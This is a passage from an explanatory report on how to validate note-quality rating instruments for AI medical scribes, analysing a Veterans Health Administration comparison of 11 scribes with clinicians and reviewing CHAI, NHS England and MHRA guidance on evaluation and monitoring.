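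The PDSQI-9's definitions keep omissions and fabrications apart, but only a test with planted errors can show whether a judge applies them.

### Which validity evidence carries over

The evidence for an instrument's content carries over best when a language model replaces the clinician as rater. A doctor who opens an unfamiliar chart needs an accurate and thorough summary whoever scores it, so the expert panel's reasons for choosing the PDSQI-9's attributes still apply. The instrument's gaps also remain, such as the lack of an attribute for contradictions.

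When a language model replaces the clinician, researchers need new evidence about how the rater arrives at a score. The model's written explanation is weak evidence of this. In the PDSQI-9 study, for example, GPT-4o praised a summary's "excellent synthesis" and gave it a 5, while the physicians' median was 2. Experiments are more informative, and they are easier to run on a model than on people. Researchers can withhold the source notes and see whether the accuracy scores change. If the scores stay the same, the model is scoring something other than accuracy.

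The physicians' ICCs don't apply to a model judge either, because they describe how physicians differ from one another. A judge needs its own reliability figures for repeated runs, different prompts and new versions of the model, since each new version is in effect a new rater. The factor analysis also needs repeating, because a judge that confuses omissions with unsupported content would produce different correlations between the attributes.

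Known-groups comparisons take little effort to repeat with a language model as the judge, but the validation study's deliberately bad summaries would be too easy a test. Fox and colleagues' pairs are much harder because they differ by one fact, and they provide a standard that doesn't depend on physicians' scores.

Model and clinician ratings may differ most in the consequences of using their scores. A vendor can't ask physicians to rate thousands of versions of a scribe, but it can run a judge on every version and keep whichever scores highest. If the judge scores shorter notes higher and misses omissions, a version that leaves out the patient's swollen lips will score higher than one that records them, and the vendor will release it.

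## What should a hospital establish before it relies on a score?

A hospital that picks an AI scribe by its ratings needs evidence for each step in the reasoning from the raters' scores to the decision to buy. *Rapid evaluation of artificial intelligence technology used for ambient dictation in primary care* (Reddy and colleagues, April 2026) is a useful example because it reports a comparison of 11 products by the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the health service for US military veterans. Clinicians' notes scored higher than the scribes' notes in all five test visits, but a hospital can't decide from that result alone whether to buy a scribe, or which one.

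### Eleven scribes and five visits

The researchers recorded five primary-care visits in which actors played the patients. They then asked 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians (physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers) to write notes from the recordings, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Federal Practitioner reports that three clinicians and all 11 scribes wrote up each visit, which makes 70 notes, though three clinicians for each of five visits would be 15, not 18. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing which came from software. NEJM Clinician reports that six raters scored each note, so each rater probably scored the 14 notes from one visit.

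The instrument was a modified PDQI-9 with ten attributes and a maximum of 50 points. The scores below come from EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* and Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026). The gaps in the first three rows are statistically significant.

| Visit | Difficulty in the recording | Clinicians' notes | Scribes' notes | Gap |
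|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | both speakers masked | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | none | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy consultation | patient's accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient with diabetes | both speakers' accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The back pain visit accounts for more than half of the total gap (23.5 of 42.9 points). Without it, the average gap falls from 8.6 points to 4.9.

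Suppose that a hospital wants to buy scribe X, one of the 11, on the strength of this study. Its argument would need four claims, one for each of Kane's inferences:

1. Scoring: the marks reflect the quality of the notes.
2. Generalisation: X would earn similar marks from other raters and on the hospital's own visits.
3. Extrapolation: the notes that doctors check and sign in a working clinic would be as good as the marks suggest.
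4. Decision: a scribe with such marks is worth buying.

### The marks

The raters were not told who wrote each note, which limits bias for or against software, although some may have guessed from the style. The same raters seem to have scored both kinds of note, so a strict rater would have lowered both scores. The confidence intervals for the back pain visit are consistent with this. *Study: Human notes best AI scribes across the board* (2026), a news report, gives 37.4 to 50.3 for the clinicians' average, 15.4 to 25.2 for the scribes' and 17.9 to 29.2 for the difference. If the errors in the two averages were unrelated, the interval for the difference would extend √(6.45² + 4.9²) = 8.1 points either side of 23.5. It extends only about 5.7 points, as it would if raters' strictness affected both averages and partly cancelled out in the difference.

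The case for the instrument itself is weaker. The VHA's version drops "up-to-date" and adds "free from hallucination" and "free from bias". A note can therefore lose points on two attributes, accurate and free from hallucination, for an invented statement, while an omission counts mainly against thorough. Suppose a rater deducts three points on each affected attribute. A cough note whose only fault is the invented chest examination scores 50 − 6 = 44, and one whose only fault is the missing lip swelling scores 50 − 3 = 47, although the second is more dangerous. A hospital that relies on the total assumes this weighting is right.

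The scribes scored lower on all ten attributes. According to HealthDay (2026), the gaps were largest for thorough (1.23 points), organized (1.06) and useful (1.03). Awesome Capital reports gaps of 0.9 for freedom from hallucination and 0.7 for freedom from bias. Reddy and colleagues concluded that the shortfall was "broad rather than isolated", but a halo effect would produce the same pattern, because raters who disliked a note may have marked it down on every attribute. A noisy room could make a scribe lose facts, but it is much less clear why scribes would write more biased notes than clinicians who heard the same conversation. The buyer should ask whether the raters checked each note against the recording and marked the errors they found, because marked errors would show how much of each gap is real.

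### Other raters, other visits and one product

Six raters per note is a generous number. If one rater's reliability is between 0.17 and 0.41, as the original validation of the PDQI-9 suggests, the average of six raters has a reliability between 0.55 and 0.81. A reliability of 0.55 would be too low for ranking individual notes, so the hospital needs the reliability figure for this version of the instrument and these notes.

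Five visits are a much smaller sample. Only one of them has noise, and it also differs from the others in patient, complaint and conversation, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 23.5 points is due to noise. Recording the same script with and without noise would isolate its effect. The non-significant gaps in the two visits with accented speech don't show that the scribes matched the clinicians, because a study this small could easily miss a true gap of three points.

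The average gap also depends on the mix of visits. In the study, noise affected one visit in five. If it affected one in 20 of the hospital's visits, and the rest resembled the study's other four, the average gap would be 5.8 points instead of 8.6 (0.05 × 23.5 + 0.95 × 4.85 = 5.8).

The hospital is buying one scribe, X, but the published figures are averages across 11 scribes. The researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting the results for particular vendors. In the pharmacy visit, X might have scored 43.3, higher than the clinicians, while the other ten scribes averaged 35.6, which would still give the overall average of 36.3. X could also have scored the lowest of the 11.

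Even with the names, five notes per scribe would be a poor basis for ranking them. Take the variances used earlier to compare two scribes, 0.57 between one scribe's notes and 0.43 for other errors. Six raters on each of five notes give a scribe's average a variance of 0.57 / 5 + 0.43 / 30 = 0.128. Two scribes would then have to differ by 1.96 × √(2 × 0.128) = 1.0 standard deviation of a single mark before the difference was significant. Spreading the same 30 ratings over 30 visits, with one rater each, would halve that. (Both figures would be smaller if the two scribes struggled with the same visits.)

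The products may also have changed. The comparison was part of a government competition, and Federal News Network reported that teams had until January 5, 2024 to take part. If the 11 scribes were entries from that round, a hospital buying one at the end of 2026 would get a version almost three years newer, which could be much better but for which the hospital would have no score.

### Drafts and signed notes

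All the scribes' notes in the study were unedited drafts. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that clinicians usually edit the draft, so the study misses "the postediting note that would actually go into the chart". Editing should close part of the gap, but how much is uncertain because the scribes' largest deficit was in thoroughness, and a doctor checking a draft has to remember what it left out.

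The clinicians' notes were not typical either. The note takers worked from a recording, with no patients waiting, so they probably wrote better notes than they would at the end of a long clinic. But they could not see the patient, so they missed anything the examination found that nobody mentioned, which a doctor in the room would know. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, points out that a scribe has the same limit and can document only what somebody says aloud.

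In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the small outpatient trial that compared a scribe with clinicians' current practice, the scribe scored slightly higher on a different version of the instrument. One would expect this if the VHA's conditions inflated the human notes' scores.

The last part of this step, from good signed notes to safer patients, has almost no evidence behind it for any scribe.

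### The purchase

Reddy and colleagues advise clinicians to treat a scribe's output as a draft to review and edit. The advice is sensible, but they did not test whether review brings the drafts up to the clinicians' standard.

The hospital also has to weigh note quality against scribes' apparent effect on burnout and workload, as Aaron Tierney and Kristine Lee of the Permanente Medical Group wrote in an editorial published with the study. They asked that future evaluations include patients' views and "clearly define the relative importance of the domains of quality". Without such a definition, a hospital cannot tell how much a five-point gap matters. An error count is easier to act on. A 2025 study of five scribe platforms, led by Anderson, found an average of 3.0 errors per case with the potential for moderate to severe harm.

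A hospital needs less evidence to pilot a product than to adopt it. In May 2025, according to its *Special Notice*, the Department of Veterans Affairs intended to give contracts to two winners of the competition, Abridge AI and Carahsoft Technology, for pilots in its own clinics. A product only has to be promising enough to try while staff watch for errors, and blind ratings of simulated visits are reasonable support for that. The pilot can then produce signed notes from real visits, which the simulation could not. Reddy wants scribes evaluated before, during and after their introduction, according to Melillo's (2026) report from the meeting where Reddy presented the results.

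The study therefore supports piloting a scribe and gives good reason to test any candidate in noisy rooms. It doesn't support buying X for every clinic, because the second and third claims would rest almost entirely on assumptions.

### What official and professional bodies ask for

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US association of health systems and technology companies, gives the most specific advice on instruments. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends the PDQI-9 over QNOTE and similar tools because the "PDQI-9 is best used for obtaining human feedback on note quality". CHAI wrote this advice for models that draft discharge summaries, so a hospital that cites it for an AI scribe is applying it to a different kind of text.

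CHAI lists the PDQI-9 as a measure of usefulness. It recommends measuring safety by the rate of toxic language, and reliability by repeated runs of DocLens, an automated method that checks a summary's facts against an expert's summary. Toxic language is a minor danger in a discharge summary compared with a missing drug reaction, which DocLens would catch only if the expert had included it. For fairness, CHAI recommends comparing PDQI-9 scores between groups of patients. This is good advice that would have suited the VHA's comparison, where accents appeared in only two visits. But CHAI leaves blank the fields for how often to monitor and who should do it, and its post-deployment section has headings but no methods.

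NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, updated in July 2026, is more demanding of hospitals and less specific about method. Hospitals should "ensure users review and approve any product outputs prior to further actions" and carry out "ongoing audits of clinical documentation". They should also get suppliers' evidence on errors and omissions, including validation by clinicians. The strictest requirement is that "your monitoring data should be collected and analysed independently from the manufacturer's", which a hospital would not meet if it relied on a vendor's own ratings or editing statistics.

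NHS England limits pilots to four months. That is long enough to collect plenty of notes, since 20 doctors who each see 15 patients a day produce 24,000 in 80 working days. Finding enough time to read them is harder, because checking even 300 notes at ten minutes each takes 50 hours.

NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers, but a place on it is not evidence of note quality. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. According to Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, suppliers show what their products can do in a video.

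Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only summarises a conversation is not a medical device, partly on the condition that "the summary is provided for clinician review and editing or correction". The same product becomes a device if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The guidance does not cover the safe use of scribes that are not devices.

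Under NHS England's guidance, updated the same day, AI summarisation still "likely would qualify as a medical device". This wording looks like a leftover from an earlier version, and a hospital should follow the MHRA, which decides what qualifies as a medical device. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) has objected that the MHRA's approach puts responsibility on individual clinicians and hospital trusts, and that regulators may treat similar products differently because of how companies market them.

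The two bodies explained the change to hospital executives in a joint letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). It includes the rule that "users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving any information generated by AVT" (ambient voice technology). It also advises hospitals to secure contractual rights to monitor performance, "including at AI model update milestones". Ratings collected before an update are evidence about the old model.

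All these rules depend on the doctor's review, but requiring doctors to check drafts doesn't show that they catch the errors. Comparing signed notes with the recordings would show whether they do, so the hospital needs to ask early how long the supplier keeps the audio. NHS England includes this question in its list for buyers.

Reporting guidelines help because published scores often lack the details needed to interpret them. CHAI mentions, but does not recommend, TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for studies of language models that covers the data, the training process and the evaluation. A checklist requires researchers to disclose what they did, but they can complete it honestly even if their study is badly designed. For a rating study, the hospital should look for the exact items, the number of raters per note, the form of any ICC, and whether raters had access to the source text.

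### Altered instruments and new kinds of note

Converting scores from altered versions of the PDQI-9 to percentages does not make them comparable. These versions range from the eight items in the outpatient trial to the 11 that Palm and colleagues used. The outpatient trial's scribe earned 93% of the maximum score and the VHA's scribes averaged 65%, but the items, raters, visits and scales all differed. The outpatient trial reported a scale from 0 to 5, on which the worst possible note earns 0%, compared with 20% on a scale from 1 to 5.

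Deleting an item can also remove the only clear place to record a fault. The VHA could reasonably drop "up-to-date" for a single staged visit with no earlier records. But some products also draw on the patient's chart when they draft a letter or discharge summary, and they can present old results as current. A hospital that used the VHA's version to rate such a product would have no item specifically for that error.

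Translating an instrument is an even larger change. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* describes the PDQI-9 as previously validated and then adapts it for Arabic and bilingual visits. The earlier evidence on agreement came from nine hospital notes in the 2012 study, and it does not establish agreement for the adapted version. One rater may fully understand a note that mixes two languages while another can read only half of it.

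A hospital needs new evidence for each new kind of note, even if the instrument's wording stays the same, because being "thorough" requires different content in each. A pharmacy consultation note may need to record the doses the patient actually takes, and a nurse's heart failure follow-up note may need the patient's weight and what the nurse taught. The VHA's other simulation, *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, used the same ten attributes for cardiology, gastroenterology, neurology and blood cancer visits, some with a translator or family member present. A rater has to know each specialty to notice what is missing, so evidence from primary-care raters would not apply to these notes.

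A hospital could gather fresh evidence with a small planted-fault test rather than a new validation study. The test would use 20 good notes of the new kind and a second copy of each, with one symptom removed or one invented finding added. Six clinicians who use such notes would score them, with three scoring each copy and nobody seeing both copies of the same note. The 120 ratings would take about 20 hours and would also give a first estimate of how well the clinicians agree.

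### Matching the instrument to the use

A hospital might use ratings for several decisions besides the purchase. When it decides whether to accept a new version of a scribe, rare serious errors matter most. If readers find none in 300 notes, the true rate is probably below 1%. After deployment, the hospital needs to know whether the error rate has risen. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% of notes takes about 430 notes from each period, or 72 hours of reading per period. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes about 46 notes from each. A monthly sample of 50 notes can therefore reveal a large, sudden rise but will often miss a gradual one.

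A general grade is too coarse for comparing products. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the notes of all six scribes it tested as good to excellent, yet found persistent omissions. The table gives a suitable instrument for each use. The numbers of raters it lists are starting points, which a hospital should revise once it has measured agreement between raters on its own notes.

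| Use | Instrument | Raters | Evidence still missing | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing products | Attribute scores with every point described, and minimums for accurate and thorough, on the same recorded visits | One per note over at least 100 visits, with each rater scoring every product equally often | Whether a lead in drafts survives the doctor's editing | The hospital needs a precise average for each product, and more visits improve it faster than more raters per note |
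| Approving a release | Count of errors with severity grades, and a veto on serious ones | Two per note on about 300 notes, and a third to settle disputes | Whether the test visits include the hospital's hard cases, such as noisy rooms | An average can rise while a new and dangerous error appears in one note out of 50 |
| Monitoring after deployment | Yes/no checks of signed notes against the recording | One per note on a random monthly sample, and a second on one note in five | Whether the error rate tracks harm to patients | Only signed notes show what the doctor missed, and the second reader shows whether a change comes from the scribe or the rater |
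| Giving feedback to developers | Errors marked in the text by type, or criteria written for the case | One to mark errors, and two to write criteria independently | Whether fixing the marked errors improves notes on other visits | An engineer can trace a missing lip swelling to its cause, but can do little with a 3 for thorough |
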